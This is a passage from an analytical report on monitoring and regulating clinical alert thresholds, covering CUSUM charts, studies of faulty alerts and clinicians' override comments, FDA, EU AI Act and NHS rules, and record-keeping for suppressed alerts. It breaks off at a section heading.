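A control chart plots a measure over time and marks the range expected from chance alone. With 90 deteriorations a month and a usual sensitivity of 70%, the conventional limits of three standard deviations either side are about 55% and 85%. If sensitivity fell to 60%, a month's result would be below the lower limit only about one time in six, so the chart would take an average of six months to detect the fall.

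A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. After each deterioration,

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *w*),

where *w* is +0.29 if the alert missed the patient and −0.15 if it caught the patient. These weights compare how likely each result is at a sensitivity of 60% and at 70%. While sensitivity stays at 70%, the total tends to return to zero, but at 60% it tends to rise. With an alarm level of 4, the chart would detect the fall after about 150 deteriorations, or seven weeks, and give a false alarm roughly every two and a half years, by a standard approximation. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier work that used CUSUM charts to track the performance of clinical AI.

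The chart depends on knowing the usual sensitivity accurately, and any bias from selective labels in the outcomes will affect it. Hospitals can also monitor the score's inputs, which are available before outcomes are known. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance.

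A change in a model's input data does not always affect its predictions. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, monitored the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admission. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged cells release. Researchers recalculated the predictions with and without a correction for the shift. The model gave this input little weight, but the researchers note that the same shift in a more important input could have affected the final score.

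A fall in positive predictive value can also be misleading. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than five million American veterans a year. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the positive predictive value for patients in the top tenth of risk fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while sensitivity hardly changed. Almost all of that fall is explained by a drop in the share of all patients who had one of these outcomes, from 3.8% to 3.0%. A hospital that saw only the lower predictive value might have raised its threshold unnecessarily and lost sensitivity.

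Counting alerts is simpler, but it works best for large faults. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) checked about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic for any whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. One alert about infection precautions fired much more often in April 2023, although its logic had no fault. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time.

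The same check would miss a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 63%, because that changes the number of alerts by only about 1%. The researchers also started with the alerts that staff overrode most often, so an alert that had stopped firing was unlikely to reach the top of their list.

### Override comments and test patients

Clinicians sometimes explain what is wrong with an alert when they dismiss it. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined these free-text comments at Partners HealthCare in Boston. Of 282 rules that had fired, 120 had at least ten comments. The researchers checked a sample of 4,868 comments against patients' records and the rules' logic. They found that 62 rules had fired at least once against their own stated logic and another 13 had left out important information, so at least a quarter of the 282 rules had a fault.

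One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that low potassium makes more dangerous. A clinician wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". The rule also fired when the laboratory entered text instead of a number, for example because red cells had burst in the sample. After staff corrected this, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

The researchers also ranked the rules by how many of their comments contained words or punctuation that suggested frustration. Of the top 20 rules, 16 had a fault, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. When they ranked the rules by how often clinicians left any comment, only eight of the top 20 had a fault. The hospital group decided that staff could read every comment, and it now emails the comments to the responsible team each day. A language model could help in larger systems. *Why do users override alerts?* describes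 using one to summarise comments and suggest improvements.

Comments on alerts can expose a rule that has been wrong since its first day, which a chart of alert frequency would miss because the frequency would look steady. But nobody can comment on an alert that never appears, so comments will not find patients who were missed because their alerts were suppressed.

Synthetic test patients can fill part of that gap. These are fictional records with values such as a potassium of 6.4 or a NEWS2 of 7, for which the correct alert result is known. The hospital runs them through the live system every night and after each software change, and somebody investigates if an expected alert doesn't fire. To test suppression, the set should include patients with a dangerous measurement and a low score, patients whose score is missing, and patients just above and just below each limit.

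Test patients reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A fictional patient with amiodarone's old drug code would have triggered the Boston thyroid alert throughout the years when it failed for new patients. The hospital therefore has to enter test patients the way staff enter real ones, with current drug and laboratory codes. It also still needs the control chart, because test patients can't reveal a change in the real patients.

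### Switching back

Hospitals can remove a bad alert quickly when it interrupts clinicians often enough. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction*, a 2026 case study, describes an interruptive alert that several committees had reviewed before launch. It fired 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time and complained, and the organisation removed it within ten days.

Suppressing too many alerts will not produce complaints like these, so the hospital needs to decide in advance when it would stop the suppression. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, temporary suspension when safety is at risk, and a plan for returning to the previous version. One missed deterioration in the weekly sample of suppressed alerts might trigger a warning. Reasons to stop might include a failed check with a test patient, a missing score,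 an alarm on the CUSUM chart, or a death that reviewers think a suppressed alert could have prevented.

The switch should be simple. If the computer keeps calculating the fixed rule's alerts and the filter only hides them, staff can restore them by turning the filter off. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to do this without waiting for a committee. Before turning the filter back on, the hospital should find the cause of the problem and repeat the silent running, because the fault may remain even if the filter looks normal again.

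Switching back by mistake does much less harm than leaving a failed filter in place. In the worked example, restoring the rule's alerts at a 300-bed hospital adds about seven false alerts a day. If the score failed and read zero for everyone, the filter would hide nearly two correct alerts a day. The hospital can therefore accept some false alarms from its control chart. If it lowered the CUSUM alarm level from 4 to 3, it would detect a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 60% in about five weeks instead of seven, but it would switch back unnecessarily about once every 11 months.

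## Which laws govern a change to an alert threshold

Suppose a hospital's nurses call the rapid response team at a NEWS2 of 7, and the hospital wants them to wait until 9 when a patient's learned risk score is very low. Printing 9 instead of 7 on every paper chart would be a policy change, and a medical device regulator would have nothing to review. If software uses a score to choose which patients get the higher threshold, the hospital may need outside review, depending on the country, who wrote the software and what the vendor said it was for.

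### Four tests in American law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. Congress narrowed the definition in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Decision support software is not a device if it passes all four of these tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
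2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

None of the tests mentions machine learning, so software that applies a fixed rule has to pass them too.

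FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, explains the agency's interpretation. A single potassium result in the record counts as medical information. Repeated measurements can form a "pattern", and software that analyses a pattern fails the first test. Routine vital signs from separate checks generally do not form a pattern, but the FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration. NEWS2 requires at least hourly measurements once a patient scores 5. The same software could therefore go from analysing separate measurements to analysing a pattern when a patient gets sicker.

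The hourly example also fails the third and fourth tests, because the software gives a specific output or directive and supports time-critical decisions, so a vendor could not make a deterioration score exempt just by having it read vital signs less often.

### Two readings of the 2026 guidance

Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software failed the third test if it supported time-critical decisions or gave a risk score for a specific disease. These two conditions clearly covered deterioration scores. The FDA dropped both on 6 January 2026.

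Some lawyers concluded that the FDA had relaxed its policy. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, so software can be put to more uses without counting as a medical device. On this reading, a vendor might not need FDA review to sell a score that only informs a nurse.

Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* rejects that reading, partly because of the examples the FDA kept or added, several of which differ mainly in how soon staff must act.

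| Exempt, or not a focus of enforcement | Device under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin | Detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff |

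The text supports Hardian Health's reading. The FDA removed time-critical decisions from the third test but kept them in the fourth, reasoning that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The fourth test also still covers automation bias, including failing to act because no prompt appeared. Software has to pass all four tests, so relaxing one does not help a product that fails another.

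The drafting caused some of the confusion. National Law Review noticed that the 6 January version still had a time-critical exclusion in at least one place under Criterion 3, and suggested that this might be an oversight. On 29 January the FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions from two pages to match the earlier change, according to the revision note in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the corrected version. Many of the examples still describe time-critical software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

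The permissive reading has some support. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the FDA now lists several risk scores among the products for which it does not intend to enforce device requirements. This applies when a product gives a single recommendation, only one is clinically appropriate, and the product passes the other tests. The guidance is not binding, and the statute does not mention time. A vendor could argue that a nurse can check the basis for a NEWS2 total in seconds, because all the points are on the screen.

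That argument is much weaker for the hospital that wants to wait until 9. The fourth test depends on a professional seeing a recommendation and being able to examine the reasons for it. When a low score silently raises the limit, no alert appears, so the nurse has nothing to review. On either reading, software that does this is very probably a device.

### What the FDA has cleared so far

The FDA has cleared some deterioration scores through its 510(k) process, in which a vendor shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In June 2024 it cleared eCART, the score that did best in the Yale comparison. The summary that Innolitics reproduces lists default thresholds of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. In a prospective test on 205,946 hospital stays, sensitivity, calculated per score rather than per patient, was 48.8% at 93 and 33.7% at 97.

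The FDA cleared eCART as an extra source of information, to be used alongside the standard of care and staff's own judgment. Adding eCART alerts to a hospital's NEWS2 calls fits that use. But if the hospital withholds a NEWS2 call because the eCART score is low, it is arguably letting the score replace the standard of care, which is not the use the FDA reviewed.

CLEWICU, a product for critical care units, comes closer to suppression because it also identifies patients at low risk. The FDA (2024) cleared its current version on the basis of minimum performance figures, which for the low-risk label are 25% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Since the label is meant to find stable patients, it presumably covers at least a quarter of the cases that stay stable and at most a tenth of those that deteriorate.

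If the hospital in the earlier worked example used a label that only just met these minimums to hide the fixed rule's alerts, and the errors were independent, it would lose 6 of the 60 correct alerts and avoid about 124 of the 495 false ones. That is about 21 false alerts avoided for each correct alert lost. The product exceeded its minimums on data from two health systems, but the same calculation gives only about 29 and 41. A hospital that accepts 86 false alerts per detected event should reject the label at all three ratios. CLEWICU predicts a different event in sicker patients, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a vendor can meet the FDA's criteria for a low-risk label without showing that the label is good enough to cancel a call. The clearance also includes advice against basing treatment decisions solely on the predictions.

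### Changes agreed in advance

A vendor normally needs a new clearance for a major change in a device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Vendors of learned scores may want to update their models often, so the FDA lets them seek authorisation for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance on these plans. A plan describes the changes, how the vendor will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the vendor can make those changes without another submission. A vendor that departs from the plan may need a new clearance, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal.

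In the December 2024 issue of the guidance, the FDA gave an example that resembles a test for suppression. A vendor that wants fewer false alarms may retrain its monitoring model if the false alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity stays within a preset margin of the original device's. Comparing each update with the original limits the total loss of sensitivity. If the vendor could compare each update with the one before, five updates could each pass while losing three percentage points, taking sensitivity from 60% to 45%.

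In the same example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. The vendor needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan included no method for testing such predictions.

A vendor could presumably use a plan to offer hospitals a range of alert thresholds. The FDA accepts plans for changes that differ between sites, provided the vendor describes the local conditions that justify them. It also suggests setting limits on automatic changes, and asks whether the vendor has criteria for going back to an earlier version. The margin for lost sensitivity would restrict the range. In the prospective eCART test, raising the threshold from 93 to 97 lowered sensitivity by about 15 percentage points, so a plan with a margin of three points could cover only a small part of that range.

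CLEWICU's actual plan is narrower than this. The vendor may retrain the models for hospitals that record more or fewer kinds of data. It must test each new model on patients from at least three geographically diverse sites, with no site supplying more than half of the data, and the model must meet the same minimum performance figures. Under the plan, the vendor may not change the criteria for raising a notification.

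### The vendor's change and the hospital's own

These duties fall on manufacturers, so the hospital's position depends on how it raises the limit from 7 to 9.

If the vendor supplies an update that does this, the vendor has given its product a new use and would almost certainly need a new clearance. The hospital should ask to see that clearance. If the hospital only chooses between settings that the vendor tested and documented, it is using the product as supplied. It still has to check that the setting suits its own patients, but it probably does not need to go to the FDA.

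The hardest case is a hospital that writes its own logic. Its software team might take the vendor's score from the record and add a line of code that raises the NEWS2 trigger whenever the score is below 20. The vendor has changed nothing, and its clearance does not cover the hospital's code. The hospital has made a new device function, according to the FDA's examples.

Federal rules in the eCFR exempt licensed practitioners, including physicians, from registering with the FDA as manufacturers if they make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice". This wording clearly fits a doctor who adjusts a tool for their own patients. It less clearly fits a group of 11 hospitals whose software department changes the alert threshold for everyone, so a hospital in that position should get the FDA's view before it starts. The exemption has no bearing on whether the change is safe.

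### Deterioration scores and triage systems in the European Union

A hospital in the European Union has to consider two sets of rules. The first is the Medical Devices Regulation. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A vendor would find it hard to justify class IIa for a score that can prevent an emergency call. All three classes require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

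The second is the AI Act, which adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. An AI system that is a medical device, or part of one, is high-risk if the device rules require that outside assessment. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it does not apply to an electronic NEWS2 chart, though the chart may still be a medical device. If a learned score moves the trigger, the Act applies to the score. American law does not distinguish between written and learned rules in this way.

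The Act can also reach emergency triage by a second route, because its Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026 Medical Device Impact Guide* places triage algorithms on this list if they are not certified as medical devices. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* suggests that some medical devices may be on it too. A score that ranks patients as they arrive in an emergency department would most clearly count as emergency triage. A score for patients already on a ward probably would not, but the first route covers it anyway.

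The date when the high-risk duties start to apply depends on the route by which a system is classified as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The new dates are fixed, although an earlier proposal would have tied them to the completion of technical standards. A vendor whose triage system might fall under both routes should plan for the earlier date.

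The Omnibus changed the date for medical devices but not the rules that apply to them. In March 2026 the European Parliament had voted to move them to a part of the Act under which the device rules, rather than the Act, would impose most of the AI requirements, but the final agreement left them where they were. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. Vendors of deterioration scores will therefore have to comply with both the Act and the device rules.

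### When a change is substantial

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already in use that the provider (usually the vendor) did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications, which gives vendors something similar to the FDA's change control plans.

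Suppose the vendor had its score assessed for prompting extra calls to the rapid response team, at any threshold from 60 to 70. A hospital that moves its threshold from 60 to 65 is making a change the vendor planned. If it instead uses scores below 20 to hold back NEWS2 calls, it has changed the score's purpose, even if the software edit is small. A hospital that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The Medical Devices Regulation has a similar rule for anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market.

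The Medical Devices Regulation partly exempts hospitals that build software for their own patients, but the hospital has to justify why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. That could be difficult, because several commercial deterioration scores are on sale.

The AI Act's high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified who benefits from this exemption. The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave an old model unchanged after August 2028, which is unfortunate if the model has drifted and needs retraining.

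### The clinical safety standards in England

England's standards apply directly to both the developers of health software (DCB0129) and the organisations that adopt it, such as hospitals (DCB0160). Both standards require a risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. They cover health software, including decision support systems, whether or not it is a medical device. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* notes that compliance is required under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

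Under DCB0160, the hospital that wants to wait until 9 would have to assess the change before introducing it, even if the vendor had already done its own assessment. A clinician responsible for software safety would list what could go wrong. The score might fail and read zero, giving every patient the higher limit, or a low score might reassure a nurse who was about to call. For each hazard, the hospital would record how likely and how serious it is, what it has done to reduce the risk, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

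The hospital approves this assessment itself, so the standard ensures that somebody has considered the danger but does not require outside approval. It also sets no minimum sensitivity. The obligation to use NEWS2 is likely to be a greater obstacle to this change. The Royal College of Physicians allows individual triggers only after a clinician has assessed the patient, so its allowance does not cover a score that raises the trigger automatically.

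NHS England is revising both standards. All 11 focus groups it held between January and July 2025 wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, according to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026. One reason for the review, according to HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards*, is that developers have moved away from "waterfall" projects, in which they finish each stage before starting the next. A single assessment before launch suits such projects better than it suits a model that the vendor retrains every few months. The existing standards apply until NHS England replaces them.

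### Why a score cannot cancel a critical laboratory report

None of these laws lets a score cancel a critical-value report that the laboratory must make. In the United States, that duty comes from the federal laboratory regulations, which CMS administers. The FDA's clearance letters for eCART and CLEWICU both state that clearance does not mean a device complies with other agencies' federal rules. Even if the FDA cleared a score for identifying harmless potassium results, the laboratory would still have to telephone about every result that reached its listed limit. The European and English rules described here contain no exception either. They govern software, and the laboratory's duty to report comes from national rules, accreditation standards and its own procedures.

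An American hospital might try to avoid the conflict by changing the laboratory's list, so that the potassium limit is 6.0, or 6.5 for patients with a low score. The regulation does not expressly forbid this, but the duty to report imminently life-threatening results applies whatever the list contains, and a potassium of 6.4 may be such a result even in a patient with a low score. The director must also sign any change to the procedure, and if the vendor retrained the model, different patients would get the higher limit without that signature.

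A separate fixed limit for patients on long-term dialysis would avoid the second problem. The director could approve it once, as laboratories already do for newborns, and it would stay the same until the director signed another change.

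## Override records and the right to override

To judge a change to an alert threshold, a hospital needs to know which alerts staff overrode, which ones the software hid, and what happened to the patients. American and European laws each require records of some of this information, mostly for other purposes, but none clearly requires a clinician to explain an override. A hospital that records only what the law requires will therefore lack much of the evidence it needs.

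Override records can also harm the clinicians who appear in them. An entry that helps an analyst find a faulty alert could help a manager or lawyer blame the nurse who dismissed it. Legislators in Washington and California have tried to protect clinicians who override software, so far with limited success.

### The feedback function in American record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency, runs a certification programme for health record software. Participation is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software for one of Medicare's programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had it, according to the Federal Register (2025).

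In January 2024 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule, which set new certification requirements for decision support (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)). HTI-1 distinguishes "evidence-based" tools, which apply rules, from "predictive" tools, which use relationships learned from data (ONC, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, 2024). The Epic index is predictive. A NEWS2 trigger or a potassium limit is evidence-based in this sense, even if nobody has shown that it helps patients.

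For evidence-based tools, the software must let users give electronic feedback and let a limited group of staff export it in a machine-readable format. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists the minimum contents: the intervention, the action taken, any user comment, the user, the date and the location. What counts as an action will probably depend on the tool's purpose, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024).

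ONC proposed the feedback requirement for both evidence-based and predictive tools, but the final rule limits it to evidence-based tools, as Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress* notes. Certified software must therefore be able to export staff responses to a NEWS2 alert, but it doesn't have to do the same for an Epic index alert. A hospital that wants to compare the two may have override data only for NEWS2, unless its vendor provides more than the rule requires.

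Connecting a fixed rule to a learned score could make this worse. If a score can raise the NEWS2 trigger, the alert depends partly on relationships learned from data, and a vendor could argue that the whole alert is now predictive. The vendor would then have no duty to provide the feedback function for an alert that previously had it.

Even for fixed rules, the software only has to offer the function, and clinicians don't have to use it. The minimum required fields also leave out the patient, so a hospital with only those fields could count dismissals but couldn't check what happened to the patients afterwards. If the software hides an alert, no user responds to it, so there is no feedback to export.

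### What HTI-5 removes

Since January 2025, HTI-1 has also required companies whose certified software includes a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Several are relevant to alert thresholds, including the intended patients, the known risks and the tool's intended role, such as whether it "informs, augments, replaces clinical management". If a vendor stated on the card that its score only informs nurses, it would contradict the card by recommending that the score be used to cancel their calls.

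ONC published its HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. The rule removes the source attributes and software companies' duty to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supply. Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026. Three of the rule's other instructions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

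HTI-5 appears to keep the feedback function. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the paragraphs that the rule removes from the decision support requirements, and the feedback paragraph is not among them. ONC's earlier *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* also marked these requirements for revision, not removal. This is only an inference from what the lists omit, so a hospital that relies on the export should check the amended regulation and ask its vendor to confirm that the function will stay.

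ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination law. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter, agrees, describing the cards as a screen that companies paid engineers to build and nobody read. Nonalgorithmic replies that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not clinicians on shift. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards.

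The objection is sound, but the cards were less useful for setting thresholds than their length suggests. HTI-1 allowed some attributes to be marked as unavailable, including the results of outside testing, performance in the hospital's own patients and the update schedule. Those are the attributes a hospital most needs to set a threshold, and it may have had to find them out for itself anyway. The larger loss is probably the vendor's written statement of what the score is for and where it should not be used.

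Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. California hospitals will get some help from SB 503, a state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to give hospitals documentation about training data, testing, and how to use and monitor the system. In *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome the requirement, because developers are generally unwilling to provide this information.

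### Activity logs under privacy law

The Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in computer systems that hold patient information. In practice, the resulting logs show which user opened or changed which record, and when. Hospitals use them, for example, to catch staff who look up a neighbour's test results.

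Such a log may show that a doctor closed an alert at 14:12, but not that the doctor had just examined the patient. It may also omit the risk score or the alert threshold at that time. The Security Rule requires hospitals to keep certain documentation for six years, but does not make clear whether this includes the raw logs.

The HTI-5 proposal would have removed 13 privacy and security criteria for certifying the software that produces these logs, including those for tamper-resistant audit records and audit reports. Gayed reports that HHS, ONC's parent department, kept all 13 after most commenters opposed the plan. Small and rural providers worried most because they have little power to demand such features in a contract. Without the criteria, hospitals would still have had to keep the logs, but they could no longer have assumed that certified software could produce them.

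### Logging and oversight in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more information about what the software itself did. Its duties for high-risk systems will apply to learned scores in medical devices from August 2028. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to automatically log, throughout its lifetime, events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, or help the hospital monitor it in use.

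Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must record the input data that led to a match and who verified it. For a deterioration score, the provider must decide which events are relevant. A hidden alert should be one of them, because a faulty score could hide many alerts without anyone noticing. The log would also need to include the score, the threshold and the model version to show why the alert did not appear.

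The software can log that a clinician dismissed an alert, but the clinician's reason is not an event inside the system, so the software can log it only if the provider adds a place to enter it. Article 12 does not require providers to do this. Even its detailed list for remote identification does not include the reasons of the people who verified a match.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, stop the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Staff cannot override the score if it prevents a call without their knowledge, so a provider would probably have to show them at least that the score has raised a patient's limit.

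Article 26 sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who can see that a score is wrong but needs a doctor's permission to call the rapid response team arguably lacks that authority. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

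Providers (under Article 19) and hospitals (under Article 26) must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If the vendor runs the score on its own servers, the hospital may have no logs, so it should secure access to the vendor's logs in its contract.

Six months of logs is not enough to monitor an alert threshold. At a 300-bed hospital, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 63% requires comparing two periods of about eight months each. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose the first period before the second had ended. The fault in the Boston thyroid alert went unnoticed for more than three years. A hospital that uses a score to change its alerts should probably keep its logs for several years and limit who can read them.

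### Two sample records

It is good practice to record both the software's output and the decision people then made. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals (22 of every 38). This reversal rate couldn't have been calculated from the final decisions alone, though it doesn't show that the clinicians were right.

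When a patient's learned score is below 20, the hospital in the earlier example escalates at a NEWS2 of 9 instead of 7. The table shows what the hospital might record about two patients with the same vital signs.

| Field | Overridden alert | Suppressed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, place and time | Patient A, ward 6, 14:00 | Patient B, ward 6, 14:00 |
| Inputs | 23 breaths a minute, saturation 94%, systolic pressure 104, pulse 112, temperature 38.6 | The same |
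| NEWS2 | 7 | 7 |
| Learned score | 34, calculated at 14:05 | 12, calculated at 14:05 |
| Model version | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Threshold in force | 7 | 9 |
| Result under the usual limit of 7 | Alert | Alert |
| What staff received | Alert at 14:06 | Nothing |
| Action | Registrar stands the alert down at 14:12 and asks for new vital signs at 15:00 | None |
| Reason | Examined at 13:50, antibiotics already started | Learned score below 20 (entered by the software) |
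| Chance of sending the alert anyway | Not applicable | 10% |
| Treatment in the next 24 hours | Antibiotics and fluids | None until 19:30, then antibiotics and fluids |
| Outcome in the next 24 hours | NEWS2 of 3 by morning | Worried nurse calls the team at 19:20, intensive care at 20:10 |

The result under the usual limit is the most important field in the suppressed record. Without it, patient B would look like any other patient below the threshold, and the hospital could not count the alerts it had hidden. The model version would let an analyst check whether an update had lowered the scores of patients like B. An analyst also needs the share of otherwise hidden alerts that the hospital sends anyway (10%) to weight those patients correctly.

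A patient's outcome is hard to interpret without knowing the treatment. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) describes a model trained on 15,000 pneumonia patients that recommended outpatient care for people with asthma. Patients with asthma had been less likely to die, but only because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Similarly, patient A's recovery on antibiotics doesn't show that the alert was false.

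The next table compares the fields with the three legal requirements. "Implied" means the law does not name the field, but the log could hardly serve its purpose without it.

| Field | HTI-1 feedback, fixed rules only | HIPAA activity log | AI Act log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | No | Implied | Implied |
| Date | Listed | Implied | Implied |
| Place | Listed | No | No |
| Staff member | Listed | Implied | No |
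| Inputs | No | No | Implied |
| Learned score and model version | No | No | Implied |
| Threshold in force | No | No | Implied |
| Rule result | Listed, as the intervention | No | Implied if the score can change it |
| Action | Listed | Only actions on the computer | Only actions in the system |
| Reason | Listed, if the user gives one | No | No |
| Treatment and outcome | No | No | No |

These requirements apply to overridden alerts. When an alert is suppressed, nobody gives feedback or opens or closes anything, so neither American requirement would produce a record. The AI Act log should still include suppressed alerts, but an American hospital that wants to suppress alerts has to arrange this record itself, ideally before silent running begins. The computer can fill in almost every field. At a 300-bed hospital, the suppression in the earlier worked example would add only about 226 records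 a month.

### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to a system's output. It covers software based on clinical guidelines as well as learned models, so it would apply to an electronic NEWS2 alert. Employers would need a policy that lets health professionals override an output in time to help the patient, when they judge this appropriate and are acting within their scope of practice. Employers would also have to train staff on when and how to do so.

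The bill does not specify whether calling the team without an alert is an override. Its definition of an output includes any "recommendation, decision, or other output", which could cover a decision to withhold a call. The nurse who called the team for patient B would then be protected. But a hospital could argue that the nurse never saw an output and so could not have contradicted one. Silent suppression relies on staff to escalate without an alert, so the bill should cover this case explicitly.

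An employer could not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise a professional for an override that complied with the bill. The penalty for retaliation could reach $76,987, or $769,870 for a repeat violation. Each employer would also need a committee on these systems that meets every quarter and has at least as many non-managers as managers.

The bill would also require an employer's policy to prohibit sharing data about whether a particular professional followed or overrode a system. The same would apply to data about a group if people could reasonably infer who was in it. When two nurses are on a ward at night, the date and place alone would probably identify them. The feedback that HTI-1 lets hospitals export includes both. The hospital could instead report overrides by month or for several wards together.

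That protection would make some useful analysis harder. In the study of kidney alerts, a few prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode most of them. An analyst could still find this pattern in records that use codes instead of names, and the bill expressly lets hospitals review how well a system performs. But a hospital would seem to break the rule if it told a department head who those prescribers were so that they could get extra training. Read literally, the rule might even prevent the hospital from sending prescribers their own figures, though the drafters can hardly have intended that.

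The ban on sharing has two exceptions. One lets an employer inform patients or their representatives about decisions in their care. The other covers legal action over malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. The bill would therefore stop a hospital from circulating a list of the nurses who override most often, but a lawyer could still obtain the record of a single override after a patient died.

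### What California signed and what it vetoed

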